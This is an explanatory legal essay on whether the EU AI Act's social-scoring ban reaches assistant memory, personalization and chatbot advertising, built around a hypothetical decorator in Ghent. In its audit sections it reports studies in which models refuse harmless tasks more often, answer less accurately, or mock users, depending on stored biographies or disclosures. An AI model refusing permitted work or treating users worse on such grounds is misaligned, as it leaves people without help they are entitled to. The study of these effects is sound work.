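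The argument for a score is based on what the inference does. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) defines a "user model" as the user-specific information that a system brings to a decision. Information counts as a user model because of its role in the decision, so it can be a readable profile, a set of attributes or an embedding, which is a list of learned numbers that a person cannot read directly. The paper is about privacy and does not address the AI Act, but its definition exposes a weakness in the first argument. If the system reaches the same conclusion about the decorator every time it reads her history, she gets the same classification on each visit, even though no file contains it.

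An "unwritten" record can still be a lasting one, because some systems store what they learn about users as numbers instead of words. *Latent Personal Memory* (2026) describes a research system that condenses each user's history into a small matrix of numbers, and Li and colleagues point to commercial pipelines that store users as embeddings. Such a record is stable and belongs to one person, so the argument from instability fails. The matrix as a whole may sort users very effectively even though, as a company could point out, no single number in it means anything. The same is true of the separate pixels in a photograph of someone's face.

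An inference that arises from one conversation, shapes one answer and then disappears is probably not a score, and it probably doesn't meet the condition about time either. A stored numerical profile that changes how the system treats a user probably is a score, at least where tests show that it separates users by some characteristic. The hardest case is a conclusion that the model draws afresh from a saved chat history each time. The conclusion is not stored, but it is based on months of data, and a company could choose this design precisely to avoid having a label on file. The European Commission's warning about circumvention concerns only the time condition, but its reasoning applies equally here. A court could rule either way on whether such a conclusion is a score.

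### What a wide test costs

Almost any memory an assistant keeps for long can pass this test. The memory "Plays the cello" records an interest, places the user in a group and may draw on months of chats. The ordinary preferences that Dash and colleagues found among ChatGPT's memories would also pass, since preferences are on the Commission's list.

Few results clearly fall outside the definition of a score. A note that an invoice template uses A4 paper does, because it isn't about a person. The ban doesn't in principle cover information about a company, but the European Commission makes an exception for a company's score that combines ratings of its individual employees and directly affects them.

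Genicot therefore seems to be right, at this stage of the inquiry, that nearly any AI rating of an individual is a social score. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) supports this view, describing credit scoring as methodologically similar to social scoring. It distinguishes the two by their data. Lenders analyse financial flows, while prohibited scoring uses information, often from several contexts, that has no evident bearing on the decision. Inspecting the scoring method will not separate a lawful score from an unlawful one, so the tests on treatment, setting and proportion must do so.

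This approach reduces legal certainty. A provider cannot confirm at the design stage that a memory feature will be lawful, because the note about the cello, though unchanged, stops being harmless once another department lets the pricing software read it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the AI Act tacitly assumes systems with clear boundaries at deployment and fairly stable risks afterwards. The paper is about AI that acts with little supervision, but a memory that grows and rewrites itself fits that assumption poorly in a similar way.

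In an inspection, the European Commission also expects providers and deployers to show that a scoring practice is legitimate and to account for the types and sources of data, so a company with a harmless feature may have to keep that paperwork ready. The practitioners who complained about the draft profiling guidance faced a milder version of this problem, because profiling is lawful if a company follows the rules, whereas classifying a result as a score is the first step towards a ban.

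A narrower test would be easy to evade, though. Companies choose the format in which their software describes users, so if the test depended on format, they could avoid the law by replacing a category with a sentence. That is a good reason to accept the uncertainty of a broader test. For the same reason, an assessor should treat "doubtful" as "yes" for the time being, note why in the record, and end the inquiry at this point only if the answer is a clear "no".

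## Testing whether anyone is treated worse because of it

Suppose an assessor has provisionally counted two items on the decorator's account as scores: the misuse risk level, and a memory entry that labels her "in debt". The ban applies only if one of them leads to worse treatment. The assessor has to find out whether the assistant serves her less well than it serves other people, and whether the score is the reason. The decorator cannot tell from her own conversations, because she doesn't see other people's answers, and a refusal or a poor answer can have many causes, including chance.

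### What "leading to" requires

The European Commission reads "leading to" as requiring that the score cause the treatment. Its Guidelines loosen this requirement in two ways.

The Commission also counts systems that are merely capable of producing worse treatment, even if nobody has been treated worse yet. Tests on invented users can therefore count as evidence. But any language model can give anyone a bad answer, so "capable" needs a limit. A reasonable one is to require a demonstration that the score worsens treatment, such as a repeated test in which the answers get worse when the tester changes only the stored label.

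The score also need not be the only cause of the worse treatment if it plays a "sufficiently important role", for example when a public authority combines an AI rating of people's trustworthiness with a human assessment of other facts. In an assistant, the other causes are usually the wording of the request, the model's general caution and the randomness in how it generates text. If the assistant refuses the decorator's question about the phone lock, the assessor should ask whether it would have answered without the risk level on her account. If it refuses everybody who asks that question, the risk level made no difference.

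The Commission sets no threshold for "sufficiently important". Removing the score and watching what changes is the most direct way to measure its role.

### Worse than whom

The article bans both "detrimental" and "unfavourable" treatment. Detrimental treatment involves some harm, but unfavourable treatment only requires that a person fares less well than others because of the score. The Commission's example is an authority that singles people out for extra fraud inspections, which treats them worse than neighbours who aren't inspected, even if their papers are in order. The decorator therefore need not show that a refusal cost her money. It is enough that the assistant refuses her harmless requests more often because of the label, even if she gets her answer on the second try. Because this bar is low, the article's other conditions have to keep trivial cases out.

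The scoring ban can apply even if the person treated worse does not belong to a group that discrimination law protects, such as people of a particular religion, age or ethnic origin. People behind on their rent are not a protected group, so the ban may help the decorator where discrimination law does not.

Rewarding some people can also count as treating everyone else less favourably. Suppose the company's software labels certain users "promising customers" and sends their questions to a stronger model. The decorator gets the same answers as before, but she is now treated worse than they are. However, the Commission places an online shop that offers faster returns to customers with a good purchase history outside the ban, because the advantage is justified and proportionate and everyone else keeps the standard process. Higher limits on a paid plan are a clearer case, since payment decides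 who gets them and no rating is involved.

The relevant comparison is therefore between users. Asking the assistant the same question with memory on and off shows whether memory changed the answer, but would miss a reward that only other users receive.

### Early tests with names and biographies

Researchers look for unequal answers by repeating a question many times and changing only the information the model has about the person asking. The largest early test, OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), generated new answers to the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations as if the users had had different names. First-person fairness means fairness to the person using the chatbot, whereas most earlier work studied fairness to people ranked by software, such as job applicants.

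The study covered six models and 66 kinds of task. It found no significant differences in accuracy or clarity by gender or race, and harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of pairs of answers on average. The rate exceeded 2% when users asked the older GPT-3.5 Turbo to write a story. OpenAI still listed a first-person fairness evaluation in the system card, or safety report, for the later GPT-5.6.

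A memory can reveal much more about a user than a name, though. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed short user biographies before 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Claude Opus refused to answer almost 11% of the time when the biography described a foreign user with little education, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such rise in refusals, but all three models were less accurate for less educated users on the questions about misconceptions.

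The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of Claude's replies to less educated users. One reply called a question "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". The researchers had generated most of the biographies with a language model and warn that these may be caricatures, which could exaggerate the effect. The models are also long out of date, so the study is evidence of what can go wrong but provides little information about current products.

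### Refusals

*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) studied refusals using 176 harmless tasks for agents, which are models that carry out work in several steps with software tools. Each model attempted the tasks with no personal information, then with a bland biography of a project coordinator who likes films and travel, and then with the same biography plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition."

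| Share of harmless tasks refused | No biography | Bland biography | Biography with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 13.1% | 15.9% |

The tasks are harmless versions of harmful ones, which probably explains why refusals were so common even without a biography. For Opus, more than half of the total rise came from the bland biography, which didn't mention mental health. The mental health disclosure added another 7.9 points. With only 176 tasks per condition, the 95% interval for that addition is about −2 to 18 points, treating the two sets of runs as independent. Yildirim likewise describes the disclosure's effect as typically modest and not always significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

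The effect may occur because the model is extra careful with someone it treats as vulnerable, because a keyword triggers stricter safety software, or because the biography distracts the model from the task. A smaller test with sentences about physical disability or chronic illness did not consistently reproduce the effect. The explanation hardly matters for causation, because in each case the sentence in the biography would have changed the outcome. It matters more for whether the treatment is justified.

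*Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) seems to point the other way. It reports that neither GPT-4 nor a LLaMA model refused any request from eight user identities that differed in age, gender and country of birth. But each identity made only 30 requests, and zero refusals in 30 is consistent with a true refusal rate of nearly 10%. A test that small could easily miss differences of a few percentage points, like some of those in the table.

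The tone of the answers did vary. GPT-4 hedged more often when advising younger users, especially young men, with a frequency of 0.73 to 0.77, compared with 0.40 to 0.50 for older users. It is debatable whether this is worse treatment, since a hedge can be useless padding or an honest warning.

### Accuracy

Accuracy is easier to judge than tone if the right answer does not depend on who is asking. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a standard test of emotional understanding, in which the model reads about a situation and chooses what the person in it most likely feels. Nine reviewers flagged questions whose answers might reasonably vary between users, and the researchers dropped these, leaving 33 of the 42. They then gave 15 models invented memories of either advantaged users, with money and connections, or disadvantaged ones.

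| Correct answers | No memory | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6% | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 58.7% | 65.6% |

Six of the models did significantly better for advantaged users, by 1.3 to 5.2 points. The small Qwen2.5 7B did better for disadvantaged users, and the other eight models showed no significant gap.

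With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, turning memory on lowered results by more than ten points even for the advantaged user, while the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged users was under three points. Most of the loss came from having a profile at all. An assessor who only compared memory on with memory off might blame the label for the whole loss. Only the smaller gap shows how being disadvantaged affected the answers, and that is the part a social score could explain.

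Other work finds many more differences but gives less evidence about who is treated worse. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports that Llama 3 and Qwen3 changed their answers with the user's identity on more than half of the questions in some applications. That count includes any statistically significant change, in either direction.

Answers also vary between real accounts. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste the same 13 prompts into their own accounts. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time in tests without user history, but only 35% of the time in people's accounts. On one medical question, users received all four possible answers, although the researchers had picked questions the models already answered inconsistently. Tests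 without user history therefore understate how much answers differ in practice. But real accounts differ in many ways at once, so the experiment cannot link a worse answer to any particular label.

### Advice on pay and personal problems

*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) tested how Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash advised job candidates with the same qualifications, experience and occupation. In the main experiment, only the candidate's first name and pronouns changed. Across 80,000 queries, every model recommended a higher salary target for men. The gap was $1,594 for Llama and $15,915 for Claude. An earlier round of 6,000 queries, in which candidates stated their gender, found an average gap of $2,408.

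The models also ranked 25 things a candidate might negotiate. They were more likely to rank remote work and parental leave higher for women, and company shares and relocation help higher for men. The prompts contained no information about children or family plans. The ranking is harder to condemn than the salary gap, because some women do want parental leave more than shares. A candidate who follows the lower salary advice may ask for less. The researchers did not observe real negotiations, so a loss of pay is likely but was not measured.

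Advice on personal problems shows a less consistent pattern. Fang and colleagues also had three models recommend how a user should handle anger, sadness or fear, and scored the choices against expert rankings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did significantly worse for women and non-binary users than for men, while a small Qwen model did better for them. An assessor therefore cannot assume that one model's result applies to another, even when the label is the same.

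### A paired-profile audit

An assessor can find out what the "in debt" label does by comparing two test accounts that differ only in that label. The figures below are invented.

Both accounts belong to a self-employed decorator in Ghent. Account A's memory contains a note that the rent is up to date, and account B's contains the note "in debt". Account A needs a note too, because in Yildirim's experiment even a bland biography raised refusals. The assessor sends the same 1,000 harmless requests to each account, each in a new chat. Someone who does not know which account an answer came from marks whether the assistant refused.

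Suppose the assistant refuses 60 requests from account A and 90 from account B, or 6% and 9%. The difference is 3 points. To see how far chance could have moved it, the assessor calculates a 95% interval:

difference ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates and n is the number of requests per account. The square root is about 1.2 points, so the interval runs from about 0.7 to 5.3 points. Because the interval excludes zero, it is fair evidence that the label raises refusals, though the true effect could be tiny or nearly twice the measured one.

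With 200 requests per account and the same percentages, the interval widens to between −2.2 and 8.2 points. This result does not show that the assistant treats the accounts equally, because it is as compatible with a gap of 8 points as with a small gap the other way. If the true gap is 3 points, an audit of this size will miss it about four times in five, and an audit with 1,000 requests per account will still miss it more than one time in four.

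The assessor can do better by comparing the outcomes request by request, since both accounts received the same requests. Suppose that, of the 1,000 requests, the assistant refused 50 for both accounts, another 10 for account A only and another 40 for account B only. Requests with the same outcome for both accounts don't show whether the label made a difference, so the calculation uses only the 50 with different outcomes.

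| Requests per account | Refused, A and B | Interval, ignoring the pairs | Interval, using the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 and 90 | 0.7 to 5.3 points | 1.6 to 4.4 points |
| 200 | 12 and 18 | −2.2 to 8.2 points | −0.1 to 6.1 points |

The smaller audit remains inconclusive, but large effects can be detected with far fewer runs than small ones. In the invented record of the decorator's laptop advice, instalments came up in 7 of 10 answers with memory and 1 of 10 without. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide only about one time in fifty.

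To test whether the label caused the difference, the assessor should delete "in debt" from account B and send the requests again. If the refusal rate falls back to about 6%, the label was the cause. If it stays near 9%, the company may be using something else, such as a risk level that the memory page does not show.

Several practical details can spoil the audit:

- Developers can reach the models through a programming interface (API), which is quicker than using the chat product but may give different results. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, compared the two routes for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and found accuracy 3.4 points higher through the API on average. Born and colleagues' salary gaps might therefore be larger or smaller in the apps that people use. An audit of a product should go through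 the product, even though it is slow. At the researchers' own limit of 150 queries every three hours, 2,000 requests would take 40 hours.
- The assistant may save new memories from the test requests, so the two accounts could drift apart during the audit. Temporary chats do not solve this if they also switch off the memory under test. The assessor should check both memory pages at intervals and restore them if they have changed.
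- An assessor who tries 20 harmless labels should expect about one false alarm at the 95% level. It is better to name the main comparison in advance, as Born and colleagues did for their larger experiment.
- Using a language model to mark the answers saves time, but people should check a sample. In Eloundou and colleagues' study, the model's ratings agreed closely with human ratings on gender stereotypes and less well on racial ones.

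Even a convincing audit is weak evidence about why the assistant refused a particular person. If the label raises refusals from 60 to 90, roughly 60 of the 90 would have happened anyway, so the chance that the label caused any given refusal is about one in three. A claim could still succeed, because the article also covers treatment of "groups of persons", and the audit shows that people with this label fare worse as a group.

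### Differences that serve the user

Personalization is often meant to produce unequal answers. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in the conceptual study *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, note that its benefits and risks are hard to separate. In *ConsistencyAI* (2025), for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used analogies to explain border security to users under 21, comparing border documents to showing a library card. That may suit a 14-year-old but irritate a 20-year-old who studies politics.

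*Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proposes that when a question has a right answer, the wording and complexity may change with the user, but the facts should not. By that rule, the library card is acceptable as long as young users receive the same facts as everyone else. The rule cannot settle which laptop the decorator should buy, because there is no single correct laptop.

It helps here to ask how the assistant used the memory. *ConMem* (2026) describes an automated check that compares answers given with and without a memory and sorts the memory's effect into one of four classes. The examples from the decorator's case are invented.

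| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | The memory is relevant, supported by what the user said and kept within its proper scope | It suggests laptops within the budget she named |
| Unnecessary | The personalization is mild but irrelevant | It mentions her budget in an answer about paint |
| Neutral | The memory made no real difference | It explains a tax form as it would to anyone |
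| Risk | The memory is unsupported, over-generalized, invasive or in conflict with other information | It tells her no bank will lend to her, because of two months' rent |

The check does not measure which answer is better, so a "risk" result is a reason to look more closely, not proof of worse treatment. An assessor still has to compare what the decorator received with what other people did. A cheap laptop probably serves her if she asked for one, or if the answer also shows the better machines and explains why they are ranked lower. Hiding the better machines because of a debt she mentioned in March takes a choice away from her. Suggesting instalments to someone already behind on the rent looks even worse, and the same answer may contain both helpful and harmful suggestions.

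User satisfaction is an unreliable guide to whether personalization treats someone worse. In *Biased or Personalized?*, Entezami and Endres (2026) had GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 build 800 websites for invented users who gave only a name and an age. Men's sites used more blue, which hardly disadvantages anyone. Online shops built for women contained fewer files and less JavaScript, the code that makes pages interactive. That could mean a simpler shop or a poorer one, and an assessor would have to test whether the basket and the payment page work. In a separate study, 20 people made websites with their own ChatGPT accounts and mostly associated personalization with the content, not the design or code, so users are unlikely to complain about differences in design or code.

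### When unintended bias is the consequence of a score

Probably no company sets out to refuse people in debt, but it can still be responsible for doing so. The article bans AI systems "for" the evaluation or classification of people, which the Commission takes to mean systems that someone intends or uses for that purpose. The treatment that follows need not be intended, as long as the system can produce it. A company that uses a classification is therefore responsible for side effects it did not plan, but it may have a defence if it never classified anyone.

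The gaps Born and colleagues found in salary advice illustrate that defence. Each query was independent, and the model responded to a first name. Anything it inferred about gender affected only one answer, so there was no evaluation over time and probably no social score. A company that offered such advice might still face a discrimination claim.

The case is different if the software stores the characteristic and uses it for months. In the hypothetical audit, the company kept the label "in debt" and its software added it to new conversations. Refusals rose while the label was there and fell once it was removed. On those facts, the label caused the extra refusals, whatever the company's reason for keeping it.

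The company could reply that its memory exists to make the assistant helpful, that the extra refusals come from the model's training, and that a ban with such high fines should be read narrowly. The training argument is weak, because a score need not be the only cause of the refusals. The purpose argument is stronger, particularly if the memory only records her remark about the rent without turning it into a category. The question would then again be whether the entry is a score at all.

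A harder case is a user who writes in broken English and gets poorer answers in every conversation, even though the assistant stores nothing about her. Her treatment is as persistent as the decorator's, but it comes from the text of each message. If no record or conclusion carries over between conversations, the scoring ban probably does not cover it. This is awkward because she may be worse off than a user with a stored label.

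Once an audit has shown a difference in treatment, the company can no longer call it unforeseeable. Retraining can reduce the difference. Fang and colleagues retrained two small models on 500 examples that rewarded ignoring irrelevant personal details. In one model, the gap in favour of advantaged users shrank from 1.7 points to 0.4. In the other, it went from 5.5 points in their favour to 2.3 against them. Both models also became slightly worse at following instructions.

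An accidental difference in treatment can be harder to defend than a deliberate one because it has no purpose behind it. The Commission gives the lack of a legitimate aim as an example of "unjustified" treatment. A provider that restricts an account for safety reasons can point to an aim, but a provider whose assistant refuses a decorator's harmless questions because she once fell behind on the rent cannot. If the label is a score and the audit is sound, the company could argue little except that the difference is too small to matter.

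## Deciding whether data has moved into an unrelated setting

Once an audit has shown that a score leaves someone worse off, the assessor has to trace the score's data to its source. Article 5(1)(c) bans worse treatment in "social contexts that are unrelated" to those the data came from. This part of the ban has no proportionality test, so even a mild disadvantage can breach it. In the decorator's case, the assessor has to check whether something she said about her rent or her health has counted against her in an unrelated part of life.

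### What makes a setting unrelated

In paragraph 166 of its Guidelines, the European Commission sets two conditions besides worse treatment. The data must come from a social context unrelated to the one in which the scoring takes place, and the system must use the data "without an apparent connection" to the purpose of the evaluation or in a way that leads to generalised surveillance. The Commission adds that this mostly happens against people's reasonable expectations and in breach of data protection law.

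The Commission's examples sort data by relevance. A tax authority may pick returns for inspection by income and property, but not by social habits or internet connections. A labour agency that decides who gets support may look at age and education, but not at chronic illness, addiction or marital status. The labour agency is more like an assistant because it interviews the people it scores. One conversation can apparently contain data from several contexts, although the Commission does not specify which facts came from the interview.

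Relevance has to mean more than statistical usefulness. In another of the Commission's forbidden cases, an insurer obtains people's spending data from a bank and uses it to price life insurance, even though spending on cigarettes or skydiving probably helps predict death. If any correlation made data relevant, the rule would forbid almost nothing, because companies seldom score people on data that predicts nothing. Data collected elsewhere can still be related to its new use, since the Commission lets a system gather health data from various sources to diagnose patients.

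The article compares the setting of the data with the setting of the treatment, but paragraph 166 of the Commission's Guidelines also compares the setting of the data with the setting of the scoring. Suppose the company labels the decorator "in poor health" based on her chats, and a letting agency then turns her down because of the label. Under that wording, the company could argue that the data and the scoring share one setting, the assistant. That argument should fail, because the refusal takes place in the rental market and the article ranks above the Guidelines.

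### Purpose limitation

The GDPR's purpose limitation principle is an older, related rule. It requires companies to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and not to use it later in ways incompatible with them. The Future of Privacy Forum sees a clear link between this principle and the unrelated-context rule, particularly where a person could not have foreseen the new use. To judge compatibility, a company must weigh factors such as the link between the two purposes, the setting in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is and how the new use would affect the person. Someone assessing an AI score can use the same factors to judge whether the data has moved into an unrelated context.

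The two rules can still give different results, because companies define their own purposes. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (4 June 2026 version) lists personalizing a user's experience "across our Services" as one of its purposes. If the decorator used ChatGPT, OpenAI could take her rent arrears into account when choosing a laptop without any change of purpose, even though the remark would have moved from housing to shopping.

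Selling advertising space to other companies was not on that list. OpenAI began showing ads in 31 European countries on 24 August, according to *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (Zoltan, 2026). A week later, *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the company was updating its policy. If OpenAI used chats from before the change to choose European ads, it would face a purpose limitation question even if the ads made nobody worse off.

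A company can often use data for a new purpose under the GDPR if the person agrees, but Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act has no exception for consent. The decorator's agreement would help the company by showing that she expected the new use, but it would not by itself make an unrelated setting related.

A vague purpose makes both rules hard to apply. The Dutch tax administration's FSV system recorded signs of fraud from the administration's own files, other authorities and third parties. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Dutch data protection authority found no legal basis for the system and considered its purpose insufficiently defined. That case did not involve the AI Act, but an assistant that remembers things "to be helpful" has a similar weakness, because the purpose is so broad that nobody can show a fact is irrelevant to it.

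### Contextual integrity

In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out contextual integrity, an account of why moving information can be wrong in itself. In her account, each social setting has norms about who may pass what kind of information about whom, to whom, and on what terms. For example, a patient tells a doctor about a tremor on the understanding that the doctor will keep it confidential. The doctor can mention it to a specialist, as the patient expects, but mentioning it to the patient's employer would breach the norms under which the patient spoke.

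The Commission's remark about reasonable expectations comes close to this idea. Considering expectations also makes up for a weakness of purpose limitation, because a company can define its purposes as broadly as it likes but has much less control over what people expect. But assistants are only a few years old. Patients and doctors have had a long time to settle what a doctor's surgery is for, while users of the same assistant may disagree about whether it is more like a search engine or a friend.

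### One context or many

People tell a general assistant about their health, work, debts and family in the same chat window, and one company decides how all of that information is later used. The provider can make a serious case that this is a single context, because each user has one account and the product offers memory as a feature. Someone who mentions a nut allergy while planning a dinner would be annoyed if the assistant suggested a recipe with nuts the following week. The Commission also lists behaviour "when using certain services" as a kind of social behaviour, so using a service could itself be a context.

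Data given to a single recipient can still come from more than one context. Otherwise, a government that handled taxes, schools and housing through one chatbot could score its citizens on everything they told it, even though a government that rates people across many areas of life is the clearest of the Commission's examples of forbidden scoring. The Commission also says, when it explains social behaviour, that the same entity may collect data from multiple contexts "in a centralised way".

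Treating each conversation as its own context would protect users better, but the law would then depend on when users choose to start a new chat. One user keeps a thread open for a year and another starts a new one for every question. Every use of memory, including the satay warning, would also cross a boundary.

The part of life a remark belongs to is a better guide. The assessor can ask whom the decorator would have told if she had no assistant. She might have told her landlord or a debt adviser about the rent, and her doctor about an illness. The assessor can then ask whether she would see how the remark connects to the later use without an explanation. It also matters who made the connection. The decorator makes it herself if she writes that she is behind on the rent and needs a cheap laptop, but the company makes it if the assistant uses the debt, unasked, when she is buying a laptop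 two months later.

Inferred traits deserve more suspicion under this approach. Kirk and colleagues argue that profiling is more likely when a system learns traits implicitly, from how people write and react. The decorator cannot choose to bring a fact into a new setting if she doesn't know the assistant has it.

Courts have not yet ruled on these questions, and people will disagree about which setting some remarks belong to. A remark about back pain from lifting paint tins, for example, concerns both health and work. When a remark plausibly belongs to two settings, an assessor should hesitate to call its use in either one unrelated, because the Commission wants the prohibitions read narrowly.

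### Do models keep settings apart?

A provider might answer that its model can judge for itself which memories are relevant. Researchers have tested this, and the results are poor.

*PersistBench* (2026) measures cross-domain leakage, in which a model lets a stored fact from one area of life affect an answer in another where it does not belong. The median failure rate across 18 models was 53%. The benchmark was made to provoke failures, so this rate is higher than ordinary use would produce. It covers only conversation, not assistants that act through software tools.

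CIMemories, a benchmark by Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), applies contextual integrity more directly. It gives models tasks on behalf of invented people with more than 100 personal attributes each, such as applying for a bank loan or writing to a landlord. Each pair of attribute and task has a label for whether sharing the attribute would be appropriate. *Privacy Collapse* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, gives medical history in a loan application as an example of an inappropriate disclosure.

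The worst model in CIMemories leaked 69% of attributes inappropriately. GPT-5's violation rate was only 0.1% on a single task, but it rose to 9.6% after 40 tasks and to 25.1% when the same prompts were run five times, because the model leaked different facts on different runs. GPT-5 is now an old model, but the pattern matters for any audit. An assessor who tested it on one letter to a landlord would almost certainly have passed it, but it would have leaked information about someone who used it for months. Models that leaked less also tended to do the tasks less well, and instructions to respect privacy pushed models towards sharing everything or nothing.

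*Privacy Collapse* found that fine-tuning (extra training on a narrower set of examples) can make a model worse at judging which memories belong in a task. A model tuned to be helpful might bring up an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A clean test result is therefore valid only until the company next updates the model.

One remedy is to store memories in separate compartments. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) tests whether reorganizing memories without changing their content reduces unwanted use. The researchers mostly avoided CIMemories because its entries depend on each other. For example, one entry records that "she" began weekly therapy, and only earlier entries show that she is the girlfriend of the user, Troy. If these entries are separated, the model may no longer be able to identify who is in therapy. A company that separates its users'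 health notes from their other memories could have the same problem.

A leak of this kind is not social scoring by itself. If the assistant mentions the decorator's illness in a letter to her landlord, it has exposed her, but nobody has yet used a score to treat her worse. The benchmarks do, however, undermine the defence that the model will separate relevant facts from irrelevant ones. The closest evidence of worse treatment is still Yildirim's tentative finding on refusals after a user discloses a mental health condition.

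### What companies do with chats to choose ads

Advertising gives a company a reason to move facts between settings. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (October 2026) reports over 100,000 advertisers so far and a total of 89 countries. The table combines OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* with Zoltan's comparison of 6 December 2026.

| Product | What can select the ads | Limits in Europe |
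|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, free and cheapest paid plans | Current chat, general location and language; with personalization on, also past chats, memory and reactions to earlier ads | No personalized ads at first in the European Economic Area or Switzerland |
| Meta AI | Chats with the assistant, which shape ads on Facebook and Instagram | Does not apply in the EU or the UK |
| Google's AI answers in Search | The search; with personalization on, also the user's Google ad profile | No ads inside the AI answer in the EU |
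| Gemini app | No ads; Google does not use chats for ads by default | Same everywhere |

The Gemini entry may become outdated, since Zoltan mentions a Google job advertisement for someone to bring ads to the app. Sources also disagree about ChatGPT's default. Pogorelec says users get a choice before personalized ads begin, whereas Zoltan says personalization is on by default wherever OpenAI offers it, so an assessor should check the account's own settings.

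In Ghent, then, a ChatGPT ad should depend on the decorator's current conversation, which removes most of the unrelated-context problem. But *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a system that interprets what a user wants over several turns of a chat. If she starts with the rent and ends with the laptop, the system may use both to choose an ad. Memory could also influence the ad if the assistant recommends a refurbished laptop because it remembers the arrears, and the ad system then reads that recommendation. OpenAI lists "personalized model responses" only among the signals for personalized ads, which suggests that other ads ignore them, but it does not explain how it keeps those responses from influencing other ads.

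OpenAI also keeps ads away from conversations about personal health, mental health and politics. This limits where ads appear but not what information is used to select them. If personalization is on, a saved memory about a user's health could in principle help select an ad shown next to a chat about holidays. OpenAI promises that advertisers never receive sensitive information, but its help page doesn't promise as plainly that such information isn't used to select ads.

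Meta began using AI chats to personalize content and ads on 16 December 2025. It says that it does not use conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show ads (Meta, 2025). The list does not include debt, so a user outside Europe who asked Meta AI how to deal with a landlord could later see loan offers on Instagram.

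Meta also collects what other people tell the assistant about a user, according to Naidu (2025) in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, a record of changes to Facebook's privacy policy. If the decorator's sister asks for advice about the decorator's debts, the decorator has never entered the setting where that information was shared. In its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), the ICO, the British data protection regulator, told Meta that the "wider public", as well as users, must be able to understand and control how its new AI product uses their data.

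### When a targeted ad breaks the rule

The Commission's exception for targeted advertising covers only ads that use relevant data, comply with other EU law and put nobody at a disproportionate disadvantage.

The legal condition is hard to meet for health data because the GDPR forbids using it without a special ground, which for advertising will nearly always mean explicit consent. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, also bars platforms from targeting ads by profiling people with such data, but that rule may not apply to a private chat because it covers services that spread users' content to the public.

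It is less obvious when an ad makes someone worse off. An ad for the wrong printer is only a nuisance. Steering people in debt towards expensive credit is worse, and so is never showing them the cheap loan that other users see. People can't notice an ad they are never shown, so an assessor needs paired test accounts to find the difference.

In *From Large Language Models to Long Lasting Manipulations*, the legal scholars Mooij and Puri (2025) object to chatbot advertising more generally. They imagine someone who asks a chatbot for advice after a break-up and gets a suggestion to buy clothes and shoes, with links. In their view, people confide in an assistant because it seems human, and the company can use their past conversations to exploit that trust. Their argument concerns the AI Act's separate ban on manipulation, but it also explains why chat data feels out of place in an ad system,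 since few people would tell a shop why they are sad.

They consider two remedies. One is to train AI to recognise vulnerable prompts and protect them from commercial use. According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI now uses similar checks to help keep ads out of emotionally vulnerable contexts. Mooij and Puri doubt that such a classifier would be free of its developers' biases. They do not discuss the risk that a company that labels users as vulnerable to spare them ads could misuse that label.

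Their other remedy is to cap the personal history that can be used to personalize an ad, for instance at ten data points. A cap is clear, but a regulator would have to inspect the software to enforce it, and even ten points can be too many if one is a diagnosis. A rule about which settings the data may come from would fit the problem better. OpenAI's European version, which uses nothing from past chats, is a crude form of such a rule.

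The need to pay for free access supports advertising in general, but it gives much less support to advertising based on memory. An ad chosen from the current question also pays for access, and it moves very little information between settings. Mooij and Puri object that access in exchange for exploitation is hardly equitable, which is a fair but limited reply to the argument that ads pay for free access.

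### Personalized prices

A personalized price is easier to judge than a personalized ad because the disadvantage can be measured in money. EU consumer law does not ban personalized prices, but it requires online sellers to tell buyers when automated decision-making has set the price. OpenAI describes choosing which ad to show but does not mention setting product prices, so for assistants, prices based on chats are mainly a risk to watch.

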